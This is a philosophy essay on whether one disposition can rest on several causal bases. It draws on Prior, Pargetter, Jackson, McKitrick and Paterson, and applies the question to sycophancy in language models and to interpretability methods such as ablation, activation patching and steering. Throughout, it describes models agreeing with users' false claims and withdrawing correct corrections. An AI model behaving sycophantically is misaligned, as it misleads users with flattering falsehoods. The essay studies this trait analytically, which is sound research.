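# Can one trait of a neural network rest on several mechanisms?

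## What is the causal basis of a disposition, and what plays that part in a neural network?

In philosophy, a disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A fragile glass, for example, tends to break when struck. The causal basis of its fragility is the property that produces the breaking, roughly the way the glass's atoms hold together. Trained neural networks also have dispositions. Some language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to agree with users' false claims, a tendency known as sycophancy. The causal basis of sycophancy is whatever in the network produces the agreement. It may be one mechanism, as the single name suggests, or several.

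### Dispositions, masks and bases

When a fragile glass is struck and breaks, the blow is the stimulus of its fragility and the breaking is the manifestation. In everyday use, "fragility" covers more than breaking when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists twisting and shaking as other possible stimuli, and splintering or (for a house of cards) collapsing as other manifestations. Most metaphysicians accept that one disposition can have many such pairs of stimulus and manifestation, and they call such a disposition multi-track, though E. J. Lowe denied that there are any. A model's sycophancy looks multi-track, since the stimulus can be a user getting a date wrong or insisting on a mistaken sum, and the manifestation can be the model agreeing outright or withdrawing a correction it has already made.

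A glass can be fragile even if it stands on a shelf for a century and never breaks. It can also be fragile and survive a blow, because someone has wrapped it in packing material. The packing is a mask, which means that it stops the basis from producing the manifestation but leaves the basis intact. (Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen object that a wrapped glass has only the disposition to break when struck without its wrapping.) Conversely, an object that would break if struck need not be fragile. In David Lewis's example, someone who hates styrofoam hears a styrofoam dish being struck and tears it apart.

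A language model can have a disposition without showing it, or behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. Developers often place a standing instruction, called the system prompt, before a conversation. An instruction to correct every factual error may keep a sycophantic model from agreeing with users, and an instruction to agree with everything may lead a model that otherwise corrects users to agree with them. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of whether a model is sycophantic.

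David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose an account of dispositions that suits a word like "tends". A thing has a disposition if it would show the manifestation in a suitable proportion of the possible cases where the stimulus occurs, and it has more of the disposition than another thing if its proportion is higher. One model would then be more sycophantic than another if it would agree in a larger share of the cases in which a user says something false. But nobody has a non-arbitrary way to weigh the cases, and anyone who builds a test for sycophancy has the same problem when choosing which false claims to include.

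Discussions of causal bases usually start from a 1982 definition by Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson, who also argued that one disposition can have different bases. They define a causal basis as the "property or property-complex" of the object that, together with the stimulus, is the causally operative sufficient condition for the manifestation. If a disposition shows only some of the time, the basis has to suffice for the relevant chance of the manifestation. The encyclopedia leaves these chancy cases aside because the deterministic ones are hard enough, but they are the normal case for language models, which produce probabilities from which software draws the next word.

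The definition allows a property-complex, so features that work only in combination count as one basis. If a glass breaks because of weak bonds and a scratch on the rim together, it has one basis with two ingredients. Similarly, if ten components of a network jointly produce agreement, that alone does not give its sycophancy ten bases. The definition also requires a basis to be "causally operative", which excludes the colour of a blue glass, since the colour is present whenever the glass breaks but does not help cause the breaking.

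An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* points out that masks are a problem for the definition. The wrapped glass has its atomic structure and is struck, but does not break, so the structure is not sufficient for breaking. The entry proposes a weaker definition, under which a property is a causal basis if, whenever an object with that property is in the stimulus conditions and shows the manifestation, its having the property, together with those conditions, causally explains why it does. This definition depends heavily on what "causally explains" means, but it allows for a sycophantic model that a system prompt keeps honest.

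Philosophers often take the causal basis of a disposition to be a categorical property, such as a shape or structure, whose definition doesn't mention what it would cause. *The Identity Theory*, an essay on how dispositions relate to categorical properties, identifies the polymer chains in a rubber band as the basis of its elasticity. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between categorical and dispositional properties. Some hold that all properties are fundamentally dispositional, and others that every property is both. The definitions of a causal basis do not depend on resolving this dispute.

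### Inside a language model

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. After "The cat sat on the", it gives some probability to "mat" and some to "banana". Software then picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A neural network computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which are also called parameters. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe two phases of training. In the first, the model predicts the next token in a large amount of existing text, and a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts the weights after each attempt to improve the prediction. In the second, called fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and further changes to the weights make highly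 rated responses more likely. Once training stops, the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. The network uses them to compute new activations from each input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that processes text in a stack of layers. A running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, passes up through the stack. Each layer has two parts that read from the stream and add something back to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, so that the numbers for "sat" can come to reflect that a cat did the sitting. An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the numbers at each position separately, and often supplies stored facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the result as a sum. Leaving out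 some rescaling steps, the stream after layer *L* is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where *h*₀ is the initial encoding of the input and each later term is what one layer's heads or MLP added.

Every term in this sum is an activation computed using the network's weights. An attention head has four weight matrices. Two produce the "queries" and "keys" whose match determines how much each position draws from each other position, a third produces the content that is passed between positions, and the fourth transforms the result before it is added to the stream. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Because the contributions add up, two components in different places can push the output the same way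 without either depending on the other, so the design does not guarantee that a trait has one source.

### Weights or activations

A sycophantic model that nobody is running has no activations and is just a file of weights on a disk. It is still sycophantic in the way the glass on the shelf is fragile, because it would agree if someone ran it and typed in a false claim. The basis of this lasting trait must exist while nothing is running, which suggests that it lies in the weights. The activations come between the stimulus and the manifestation, like the crack that spreads through the glass after the blow. Goldstein and Levinstein draw the same contrast between temporary states that belong to one computation and the more permanent weights that hold what the model has learned. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reports a corresponding argument from recent technical work, that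 if gradient descent writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them. Most research has nonetheless looked for mechanisms through the activations.

Strictly, the causal basis is the weights together with the architecture, since the same weights in a different architecture would compute something else. Within a single model the architecture doesn't change, so we can simply call the weights the basis.

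A long prompt alters the activations for everything that follows, so a model may be agreeable throughout a conversation because of something the user wrote near the start. *EigenBench* (2025) describes a method for comparing the values that models show in their behaviour. Its developers gave five language models five prompts each, one neutral and the others asking for a utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate persona. The prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in the resulting trust scores, and the underlying model for 21%. The developers take the 21% as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts, which seems fair. The exact split is less informative, because more extreme personas would presumably have raised the prompt's share.

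A trait here is a lasting disposition of a trained model that shows across many inputs, and establishing one takes evidence. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) tested dozens of models with self-report questionnaires and behavioural tasks that psychologists had designed for people, and reached the conclusion in its title. Counting how often a model endorses false claims is a more direct measure than a personality questionnaire, but the results should also be consistent across topics and wordings before anyone looks for the trait's basis in the weights.

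### Why "all the weights" is too easy

If the weights hold the basis, a quick answer is that sycophancy has one basis in a given network, the whole set of weights. Together with a false claim from the user, the whole set is enough to determine the model's chance of agreeing.

Whether one trait can rest on several mechanisms is a substantive question only if the basis of a trait such as sycophancy is the part or structural property of the weights that is causally responsible for it. The full set of weights suffices for the sycophancy, but it also suffices for the model's French, its arithmetic and its habit of apologising. It therefore cannot explain why the model has this particular trait, or why further training might remove the sycophancy and leave the French alone. If the full set counted as the basis, each trait would have exactly one basis, whatever happened inside the network, and two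 networks that differed in a single weight would have different bases for all their traits. Philosophers are similarly selective about the fragility of a glass. Its complete microscopic state suffices for its breaking under a blow, but they name its irregular atomic structure as the basis because that is the aspect of the glass responsible for the breaking.

Finding such a part is hard. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start from the observation that a network does not seem to use all its weights on every input. Some weights respond only to patterns that a given input does not contain, and others feed a neuron that the input leaves at zero. Yet the weights, taken together, are one long vector of numbers with no obvious joints. The team therefore has an optimisation procedure search for a way to split the vector into components that meet four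 conditions:

- the components add up to the original weights;
- as few of them as possible matter for the output on any one input;
- the ones that matter on an input are enough to produce the output, whichever of the others stay in or drop out;
- each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

The third condition is the most demanding. If a component is idle on some input, removing all or part of it, alone or in any combination with other idle components, should not change the output. The procedure tests this with the removals most likely to disrupt the output. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the procedure to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In the attention layers, the components they found typically spanned several heads, so a component that does one job need not match a unit in the architecture diagram. They concede in a footnote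 that readers must first accept the philosophical premise that mechanisms that each do one job exist outside toy networks.

Even a good division of this kind does not by itself identify the basis of a trait. When a model endorses a false date, the components that matter include those that produce grammatical English, which would matter just as much if the model corrected the date. The basis of sycophancy has to be what makes the model agree instead of correcting the error, and it has to recur across inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that parts of the weights that a network uses together on many inputs may belong to the same mechanism. By the same reasoning, if a model's sycophantic answers fell into two groups, each with its own recurring set of parts, that would be some evidence of two mechanisms.

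### Mechanisms and how to test for them

A mechanism is a part or structural feature of a network that carries out one identifiable step or computation behind a behaviour. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the organisation of activations and operations that together produce a behaviour. In that broader sense, a behaviour has a single mechanism almost by definition, so the definition doesn't help us count mechanisms. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together reproduce most of a network's performance on a task. A typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour, by the survey's estimate.

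A direction is a vector in the space of activations, and the further an activation lies along it, the more strongly some content or tendency is present. Directions are properties of the activations, but they are evidence about the weights, because a direction has effects only if some weights write along it and others read from it.

To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove or neutralise it, and see what behaviour is lost. They usually do this by overwriting the component's activations with zeros or an average. Zeroing an attention head's output has the same effect as zeroing the weight matrix that writes it, so this experiment on activations is also an experiment on weights. Suppose a model agrees with 80% of false claims, but only 40% after one head is ablated. The head is then necessary for half of the behaviour. The other half may come from a second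 mechanism, or from parts of the first one that the researchers missed.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces an internal value with the one that the network computes on another input. Barez and colleagues illustrate the measurement with honesty and sycophancy. A researcher runs the model on an input that it answers honestly and on one that it answers sycophantically, copies the activations of some component from the sycophantic run into the honest one, and computes

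$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{honest}}}{M_{\text{sycophantic}} - M_{\text{honest}}}$$

where *M* is a score for the behaviour. If the score is 0.1 on the honest run and 0.9 on the sycophantic run, and the patch lifts the honest run to 0.7, the component recovers three quarters of the difference. The method suits the search for a causal basis because whatever the two runs share, grammar included, drops out of the comparison. It has a weakness where the two runs hardly differ: the denominator is then close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value.

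Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. A common method takes the average activation over examples of the behaviour, subtracts the average over examples of its opposite, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs. If the behaviour rises and falls with the multiple, the direction has a causal influence on it. The model may still not ordinarily rely on that direction, since adding it can disturb several processes at once or work through a route the model does not normally use.

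All of these methods can succeed without settling how many mechanisms there are. Barez and colleagues list among the field's limits that an analysis may find a real causal pathway and miss others, which makes it hard to tell whether that pathway is the only mechanism behind the behaviour or one of several. In the sycophantic model, the same part of the weights might produce agreement whether the user is wrong about a date or a sum. Or one part might produce it for dates and another for sums, or two parts might contribute to every answer. Can a single trained network have one trait that rests on several distinct mechanisms in the same weights, and if so, what makes them the basis of one trait rather than of separate traits that share a name?

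## Why did Prior, Pargetter and Jackson hold that one disposition can have different bases?

Window panes and old shellac records both break easily, though probably not because of the same feature of their structure. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, thought it "empirically plausible" that one disposition can have different bases in different objects. They treated this as an observation about the world, and used it in an argument about what dispositions are. Their paper defends three claims:

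- the causal thesis: every disposition has a causal basis;
- the distinctness thesis: a disposition is a different property from its basis;
- the impotence thesis: a disposition does not itself cause anything.

Safety matches, for example, are flammable because of potassium chlorate, while other matches typically contain phosphorus sesquisulfide instead. A rubber band is elastic because of its polymer chains, and a metal rod can be elastic because of its lattice of atoms. Most philosophers call this multiple realisation. *The Identity Theory* uses the more exact term "distinct realisation" when two objects share a disposition but have different bases for it. Two dispositions can also share one causal basis. Jennifer McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, gives the example of metals, which conduct heat and electricity on the same basis.

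### The causal thesis

Prior and colleagues first suppose that the world is deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. McKitrick reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. If a glass is fragile, it would break if someone knocked it.
2. The closest possible situation in which someone knocks the glass is also deterministic and has the same laws as ours.
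3. In that situation, the past and the laws settle whether the glass breaks. If they settle that it does not, the glass is not fragile.
4. If they settle that it does, there is a sufficient condition for the breaking that is at work in producing it.
5. So a fragile glass has a causal basis.

Prior and colleagues then make a similar case for worlds where some things happen by chance.

McKitrick objects that premise 4 does not follow from determinism. Determinism requires that like conditions always lead to like results, but an event could follow regularly from earlier ones without anything causing it. The argument therefore also needs the assumption that every event has a cause. She also objects to the conclusion, because a sufficient condition for the breaking might lie wholly outside the glass.

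Prior and colleagues imagine a cup of toughened glass and a demon who will shatter it with lightning if anyone knocks it. The cup would break if knocked, but they deny that it is fragile, because being struck by lightning is the wrong way to break. They grant that it has some other disposition, and that the demon's dislike of the cup is part of that disposition's basis. In his thesis *Dispositions*, James Bucknell (2015) objects that this makes the basis a relation to something outside the cup, whereas the three philosophers wanted bases to be internal to their objects. The objection seems too strong, since they say they have argued only that a basis exists, not that it is intrinsic.

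Even if the breaking does have a cause inside the glass, that cause might be the fragility itself. McKitrick uses this possibility to defend bare dispositions, which have no causal basis distinct from themselves. Suppose we had a nearly complete list of an object's properties and their effects, and nothing on it explained why the object always responds to a certain stimulus in a certain way. She argues that we would still say the object was disposed to respond that way, so the idea of a disposition does not include the idea of a separate basis. An electron's charge may be a bare disposition, because physicists know of no structure inside the electron that explains why it repels other electrons. Neil Williams replies that a particle without parts may still have categorical properties that physicists cannot detect, because they learn about particles only by seeing how they react.

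Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar object that if dispositions are bare, some claims have nothing to make them true. If a glass's fragility is bare and nobody ever knocks the glass, the actual world must still be more like a world where the glass is knocked and breaks than one where it is knocked and survives, but no feature of the actual world other than its fragility accounts for this resemblance. McKitrick answers that the glass's fragility is itself a fact about the actual world, and she reaches the same conclusion in her 2003 article *The bare metaphysical possibility of bare dispositions*. Bauer's *Four Theories of Pure Dispositions* lists Alexander Bird, Brian Ellis, George Molnar and Stephen Mumford as others who accept that such dispositions are at least possible.

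If they are right, the causal thesis is not a necessary truth. It can still be true of ordinary objects, and a neural network is unlikely to be an exception. The network computes its answers from its weights, so a tendency to agree always has an underlying basis.

### Two arguments for distinctness

The distinctness thesis is where different bases in different objects become important. Prior and colleagues use labels for two possible structures, molecular bonding α and crystalline structure β. With the pane and the record as examples, their argument from multiple realisation runs:

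1. The basis of fragility in a window pane is α, and in a shellac record it is β.
2. If a disposition were identical to its basis, fragility would be identical to α and also to β.
3. Things identical to the same thing are identical to each other, so α would be identical to β.
4. But α and β are different properties.
5. So fragility is not identical to its basis.

Strictly, the premises rule out only that fragility is identical to both bases. McKitrick points out that someone could identify a disposition with its basis in some objects and not in others, as a believer in bare dispositions may want to do. This would be arbitrary for panes and records, because there is no reason to think that the pane has the real fragility and the record does not.

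Some dispositions may have only one basis in the actual world. For these, Prior and colleagues adapt a modal argument, one about what is possible, from Saul Kripke. In this argument, a possible world is a complete way that things might have been, and a rigid designator is a term that picks out the same thing in every possible world.

1. "Fragility" and "having α" are rigid designators of properties.
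2. If two rigid designators pick out the same thing in one world, they do so in every world where it exists.
3. It is contingent what the basis of fragility is, so there is a possible world where fragile objects lack α.
4. In that world, fragility is not the same property as having α.
5. So it is not the same property in our world either.

One objection is that a similar argument would refute the scientific finding that heat is the motion of molecules, since we seem able to imagine heat without moving molecules. Kripke's explanation is that we are really imagining the sensation that heat usually causes, which could have had another source. Prior and colleagues reply that fragility is different, because breaking when dropped is part of what it is to be fragile, while the sensation is only a sign of heat. A world where things without α break when dropped therefore does contain fragile things.

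Bucknell rejects this reply because a wrapped glass is fragile but does not break when dropped. He argues that breaking when dropped is therefore only a sign of fragility, just as the sensation is only a sign of heat. He is right that the simple definition fails, but a better definition could still be about what an object does. Manley and Wasserman's definition in terms of proportions is of this kind, and objects without α could satisfy it. Similarly, if a model agreed with users' false claims across a wide range of conversations, we would still call it sycophantic after learning that its weights worked in an unexpected way.

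Prior and colleagues add a shorter argument that starts from the basis. An object might have α along with another structural feature that swamps its effect, so that the object has α but is not fragile. McKitrick replies that if the extra feature works like a support inside a glass, it only masks the fragility, and the object is still fragile. If the object is not fragile, McKitrick argues, then α is not sufficient for breaking and was not the whole basis. This reply seems right, and it applies to networks too. If one component pushes a model towards agreement and another cancels the push, finding the first component does not show that the model has a basis for sycophancy.

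The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related argument from the laws of nature. If the laws could have been different, an exact duplicate of a fragile glass might exist under laws that let it bend gently when struck and spring back. The duplicate would have the glass's structure without its fragility, so by the reasoning about rigid designators, its structure and its fragility would again be different properties. The argument depends on the laws being contingent. Sydney Shoemaker holds that a property's causal powers are essential to it, and on his view nothing could have the same structural property and behave so differently. Neural networks offer a rough parallel that avoids this dispute, because what a network's weights do depends on its architecture.

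### Having some property or other

If fragility is not α or β, it must be something that objects with either structure can share. Prior, in a 1985 book, and later Jackson proposed that it is a second-order property, the property of having some property that causes breaking when struck. The property that causes the breaking is a first-order property, and philosophers say that it realises the disposition. Being coloured is similar, because a thing is coloured if it is red, blue or some other colour.

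McKitrick explains the idea with a drinks machine that Ned Block described. The machine sells a Coke for ten cents and takes only nickels and dimes. In its first state, it releases a Coke if it gets a dime. If it gets a nickel, it releases nothing and moves to its second state. In the second state, it releases a Coke for a nickel, or a Coke and a nickel in change for a dime, and then returns to the first state. Being in the first state means having parts arranged so that the machine responds in these ways, and those parts could be metal gears or wooden levers. A disposition is a simpler case of the same kind, with the stimulus as the input and the manifestation as the output.

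On this account, a model is sycophantic if it has some property that makes it tend to agree with users' false claims. Because the account doesn't specify which property, two models can share this trait without having any mechanism in common.

### Can the disposition still be identical to its basis?

David Armstrong held the type identity theory, according to which each kind of disposition is identical to the property that is its basis. He argued that a disposition is by definition whatever property plays a certain causal role, and that scientists have found which property plays it. He regarded the identity as contingent, because another property might have played the role. The modal argument is aimed at this claim, so Armstrong would have to deny that "fragility" is a rigid designator to keep the identity contingent. The word might work more like "the tallest building in town", which picks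 out different things in different circumstances.

*The Identity Theory* gives the position a more general foundation. It starts from the principle that properties are the same if and only if they give their bearers the same total causal role, that is, the same set of possible contributions to what happens. If elasticity and a structure of polymer chains make the same contributions, they are one property. But the same reasoning makes elasticity identical to a lattice of atoms in the metal rod. Writing *D* for the disposition and *C*₁ and *C*₂ for its two bases, the principle gives

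$$D = C_1 \quad\text{and}\quad D = C_2, \quad\text{so}\quad C_1 = C_2$$

although polymer chains and metal lattices are plainly different. A type identity theorist who relies on this principle cannot escape by choosing one basis and ignoring the other, since the principle applies to both.

The weak point is arguably the claim that the disposition and the basis have the same role. Polymer chains make a rubber band spring back, but they also affect how it burns, so their total role is larger than that of elasticity. The principle then does not show that elasticity is identical to having polymer chains or to having a metal lattice. This removes the contradiction only by removing the reason for believing the theory. Another way to avoid the contradiction is to identify elasticity with the property of having either polymer chains, a metal lattice or some other structure. Jaegwon Kim and David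 Lewis doubt that a property covering such different structures can cause anything.

John Heil denies that distinct realisation occurs. In his view we have a "range of similar properties all satisfying a single, moderately imprecise predicate". The elasticity of rubber and the elasticity of metal are different properties, so each can be identical to its own basis without contradiction. This fits the fact that rubber and metal stretch differently. Heil can also allow that the properties resemble each other, so calling both materials elastic still tells us something.

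Heil's reply is less convincing if the details of the behaviour match. If two objects broke under exactly the same blows and into the same pieces, a difference in their inner structure would be an odd reason to say that they had different kinds of fragility. And since almost any two objects differ a little in structure, Heil needs to say how much difference makes a new property. Similarly, if one sycophantic model agrees out of something like deference to the user and another because it fails to notice errors, Heil would say that we have one word for two traits. Whether we should say instead that one trait has two bases depends partly on how alike the two patterns of agreement are.

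### Identity between instances

Stephen Mumford gives up the claim that the kinds of property are identical but keeps the claim that their instances are. This pane's fragility is identical to its instance of α, and that record's fragility is identical to its instance of β. The two fragilities are separate instances, so it does not follow that α and β are identical. Philosophers call this a token identity theory, where a token is a single instance of a type. Armstrong similarly conceded that he had missed the possibility that different physical types could underlie mental states of one type.

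The token theory is consistent with distinct realisation, but it needs an account of what an instance is. Prior complained in 1985 that she could not see how an object's instance of one property could be identical to its instance of a different property. Ryder, in *Critical Notice of Stephen Mumford's Dispositions*, has the same difficulty with universals, which are properties conceived as single things that many objects share. Mumford's theory requires two distinct universals to share some of their instances, which Ryder calls "bizarre".

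One response is to do without universals. Some philosophers treat tropes, such as the redness of one apple, as basic, and take a kind of property to be a class of resembling tropes. A single trope could then belong to both the class of fragilities and the class of α-bondings. McKitrick argues that this leads to strange causal claims. Suppose a scale signals when a package weighs more than 20 pounds, and we put a 21-pound package on it. If the package's weighing more than 20 pounds is the same trope as its weighing 21 pounds, then so is its weighing less than 30 pounds. We would have to accept that weighing less than 30 pounds set off the scale.

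Bradley Rives defended distinctness against Mumford in 2005 by arguing that even a single instance of a disposition can have different bases. He imagines replacing some of a vase's atoms with exactly similar ones. As Bucknell reconstructs the argument, the vase survives the change, and so does its particular fragility, because that fragility belongs to the vase and the vase still behaves as it did. Its particular instance of molecular bonding does not survive, so the instance of fragility and the instance of bonding cannot be identical.

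Bucknell replies that a vase can lose some of its properties and still be the same vase, so its survival does not guarantee that this instance of fragility survives. Rives also argues that the fragility persists because properties with the same causal role are the same property. Bucknell answers that the bonding has the same causal role before and after the change, so Rives's assumption implies that the bonding persists as well.

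Bucknell's second reply is more damaging. The new atoms are exactly like the old ones, so the bonding is of the same kind as before, and Rives needs an independent reason to count it as a new instance. Even if he has one, the vase does not have two different kinds of basis. Copying a model's weights to a new disk also replaces the physical material, but it would be strange to say that a different mechanism makes the copy sycophantic.

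### The impotence thesis

Prior and colleagues derive impotence from their other two theses. McKitrick calls the argument the "no work" argument:

1. Every disposition has a causal basis.
2. The basis is a different property from the disposition.
3. Together with the stimulus, the basis is sufficient to cause the manifestation.
4. If some of an object's properties are sufficient to cause an effect, its other properties do not help cause it.
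5. So the disposition does not help cause its manifestation.

α, not fragility, therefore causes the glass to break. Jackson holds that "it broke because it was fragile" is still informative, because we learn from it that the breaking was due to the nature of the glass and not to something peculiar about the way it was struck. In his view, a property can be relevant to an explanation without causing anything.

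Most critics attack premise 4, which McKitrick calls the exclusion principle. The principle is appealing in cases with two separate events, such as two stones that hit a window at the same moment, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if most effects had two independent causes. But a disposition and its basis belong to the same object and are closely connected, so it would be no coincidence if both caused the same effect. McKitrick gives the example of a crimson cape that provokes a bull. Because the cape is crimson, it is also red and coloured, and the exclusion principle would require exactly one of these properties to have provoked the bull. She sees no good way to choose. Jonathan Schaffer goes further and argues that effects have more than one sufficient cause all the time. For example, when a big round rock breaks a window, each half of the rock would have been enough to break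 it.

In *Are dispositions causally relevant?* (2005), McKitrick compares several accounts of causal relevance and finds that dispositions are causally relevant on the most plausible of them. In *The Material Mind*, Kistler holds that dispositions can be causes even though they are distinct from their bases. He notes that Armstrong and his opponents both assumed that only the microscopic properties are causes, and disagreed only about whether the disposition is identical to them.

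Rives has a version of the argument that does not use the exclusion principle. He says the basis gives an object all the causal powers that the disposition would give it, and more, so a complete list of the object's powers need not mention the disposition. He concludes by Occam's razor, the rule against assuming more than an explanation requires, that the disposition causes nothing. Bucknell points out that this is hard to reconcile with Rives's argument about the vase, which uses the fragility's causal role to identify it over time. Rives suggests that a disposition may have merely potential powers, which it would contribute in some circumstances. But if it ever contributes them, it has causal power in those circumstances.

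The impotence thesis is the weakest of the three, and the case for different bases does not depend on it. A model has the same number of mechanisms whether we say that its sycophancy makes it agree with the user or that the basis of its sycophancy does.

### Different objects and a single object

The argument from multiple realisation compares different objects. The pane's fragility has one basis and the record's has another, but the example doesn't show that either object's fragility has two. The modal argument compares fragile things in different possible worlds. If both arguments succeed, two separately trained models could be sycophantic through different mechanisms, though only experiments could establish that a given pair is. It would not follow that one model could be sycophantic through two mechanisms at once.

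The second-order account allows an object to have several bases for the same disposition. To be fragile is to have some property that causes breaking when struck, and an object may have more than one such property. McKitrick says explicitly that if an object had two properties and either would produce the manifestation, both would be causal bases. If weak bonds and a scratch are sufficient only together, they count as one basis.

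Prior and colleagues would have had to restrict the possibility of one object having two bases, because their argument that dispositions are causally impotent assumes that no event can have two sufficient conditions that are both at work. If they are right, one base could cause the object to break under some blows and the other under the rest, but the two could never each fully cause the same breaking. McKitrick and Schaffer reject this assumption, and without it the restriction is unnecessary. *The Identity Theory* uses the case of a single object with two bases against Mumford, on the grounds that one instance of a disposition cannot be identical to two different instances.

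## Can one object have several bases for the same disposition at once?

A cloth absorbs water into its fibres and also holds it in the spaces between them. J. L. Mackie gave this example in 1973 and concluded that the cloth's absorbency has "two different bases", the molecular structure of the fibres and the larger structure of the weave. Unlike the window pane and the shellac record, which have one basis each, the cloth has both bases at once.

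Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, a thesis on belief, doubted that the example works. If a basis has to be intrinsic to its object, the spaces between the fibres may not qualify, because someone could pack the same threads so tightly that they no longer held water between them. This objection is weak because the arrangement of the threads, though extrinsic to each thread, is intrinsic to the cloth, and packing them more tightly changes the cloth.

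Whether the cloth has two sufficient bases or one basis with two parts also depends on how much water it must absorb to count as absorbent. Suppose it can hold ten millilitres, six in the fibres and four between them. Either structure alone lets the cloth absorb some water, but absorbing all ten millilitres takes both. Sycophancy also comes in degrees. Two mechanisms might each make a model agree with some false claims, while only the two together produce the rate of agreement measured in a test.

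### Distinct, variable and plural realisation

*Dispositions and Token Identity* (Paterson 2021) describes two kinds of multiple realisation besides the distinct realisation of the pane and the record. In **variable realisation**, one object has the disposition at two times, with a different basis each time. In **plural realisation**, one object has two different bases for the disposition at the same time.

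Paterson illustrates variable realisation with a vial whose poison slowly decomposes into a second poison. The vial is deadly throughout, but different chemicals make it deadly at different times. This is only a mild problem for the token identity theory, which identifies each instance of a disposition with an instance of its basis. A defender can say that the vial's deadliness in the morning is one instance and its deadliness in the evening is another. Paterson supports this reply with the example of a poisoned pill. Removing the poison removes the pill's deadliness, and then adding a different poison gives the pill a deadliness. Doing both at once should not make a difference, so swapping the poisons plausibly replaces one instance with another. This defence is not available for plural realisation, because nothing changes over time.

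Plural realisation is partial when an object has a disposition only because several bases work together. A lighter, for example, is disposed to ignite because of its fuel, flint and sparker, and none of these is enough without the others. Plural realisation is whole when there are two or more bases and each is sufficient on its own. Paterson suggests cigarette smoke as an example, because many different chemicals dispose it to damage the lungs.

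By Prior and colleagues' definition, the lighter's fuel, flint and sparker are one basis with three ingredients. Paterson counts them as three bases because he requires only that a basis contribute causally to the manifestation. The difference is only one of definition, but it affects how many bases we count in a neural network. Almost everything a network does requires many components to work together, so almost every trait would have several bases on Paterson's weaker definition. Whole plural realisation is a more interesting possibility.

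### A vial with two poisons

Paterson constructs cases of whole plural realisation from cases of distinct realisation. For example, one vial is deadly because it contains chemical A, and another is deadly because it contains chemical B. He then puts both chemicals into one vial. The mixture is deadly, and either chemical alone would be enough to make it so.

The recipe works only if one object can have both properties without either interfering with the other. It is easy to stipulate that two imaginary poisons do not react, but harder to know that two mechanisms in a network do not interfere, because both would have to read from and write to the same residual stream.

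According to Paterson, the vial is as serious a problem for identity between instances as the rubber band and the metal rod are for identity between types. He assumes that an instance of a property has a causal role, which is the set of contributions it could make to what happens. His argument is roughly:

1. If two property instances belong to the same object at the same time and have the same causal role, they are one instance.
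2. The vial's poisonousness has the same causal role as its containing A.
3. The vial's poisonousness has the same causal role as its containing B.
4. So its poisonousness is identical to its containing A, and also to its containing B.
5. So its containing A is identical to its containing B.
6. But these are not identical, because A and B are different chemicals.

If *x* is the vial, *D* is poisonousness, and *A* and *B* now stand for the properties of containing each chemical, the contradiction comes from

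$$Dx = Ax \quad\text{and}\quad Dx = Bx, \quad\text{so}\quad Ax = Bx$$

The argument has the same form as the one against type identity, except that every step concerns a single vial. If one object can have two bases for the same disposition at once, Mumford's move from types to instances does not solve the problem.

Premises 2 and 3 are questionable because chemical A might make the mixture bitter as well as deadly, and then containing A would have a larger causal role than being poisonous. Paterson's next example gives another reason to doubt these premises, although it does not help the token identity theorist.

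### Two drinkers

Suppose some people are completely resistant to A and others to B. Jones, who is resistant to A, drinks from the vial and dies because of B. Smith, who is resistant to B, drinks from it and dies because of A. Both deaths manifest the vial's poisonousness, but each is caused by a different chemical.

Paterson calls this disjunctive realisation. An object's disposition is disjunctively realised if it has two bases, and some of its manifestations are due only to the first, some only to the second, and any others to both. This is possible because two bases of one disposition can have different masks. Jones's resistance, for example, masks A but not B. Even Prior and colleagues could accept both deaths, since only one chemical acts in each.

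The poisonousness contributes to both deaths, while A contributes only to Smith's, so the poisonousness and the containing of A have different causal roles. Premise 2 is therefore false, premise 3 is false for the same reason, and the contradiction no longer follows. But the token identity theory still fails, because identical things have the same effects, and the poisonousness helped to cause a death that the containing of A did not. This shorter argument seems better than the original because it relies only on the principle about identical things and needs no rule for when two instances are the same.

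In his thesis, Paterson describes a similar case involving behaviour. An amphibious creature has one system that controls it on land and another in deep water. In the shallows both systems run, and the creature behaves just as it would if only one were running. It believes that its chin itches, and it scratches its chin wherever it is. An observer who watched only the scratching would have no reason to suspect two systems.

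The creature also helps answer the suggestion that only the parts of a mixture are poisonous, not the mixture itself. One might accept this about a vial, since each chemical is deadly on its own, but Paterson points out that it would be strange to say the same about a belief with two bases, because the whole agent holds the belief, not a part of the agent. Sycophancy is similar, since a single attention head does not hold conversations or agree with anyone. The trait therefore belongs to the model even if its bases are in different parts.

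### Is the basis both poisons together?

A defender of the token identity theory may reply that the vial has one complex basis, namely that it contains both A and B. This reply is natural if the drinker has no resistance to either chemical, since both then contribute to the death.

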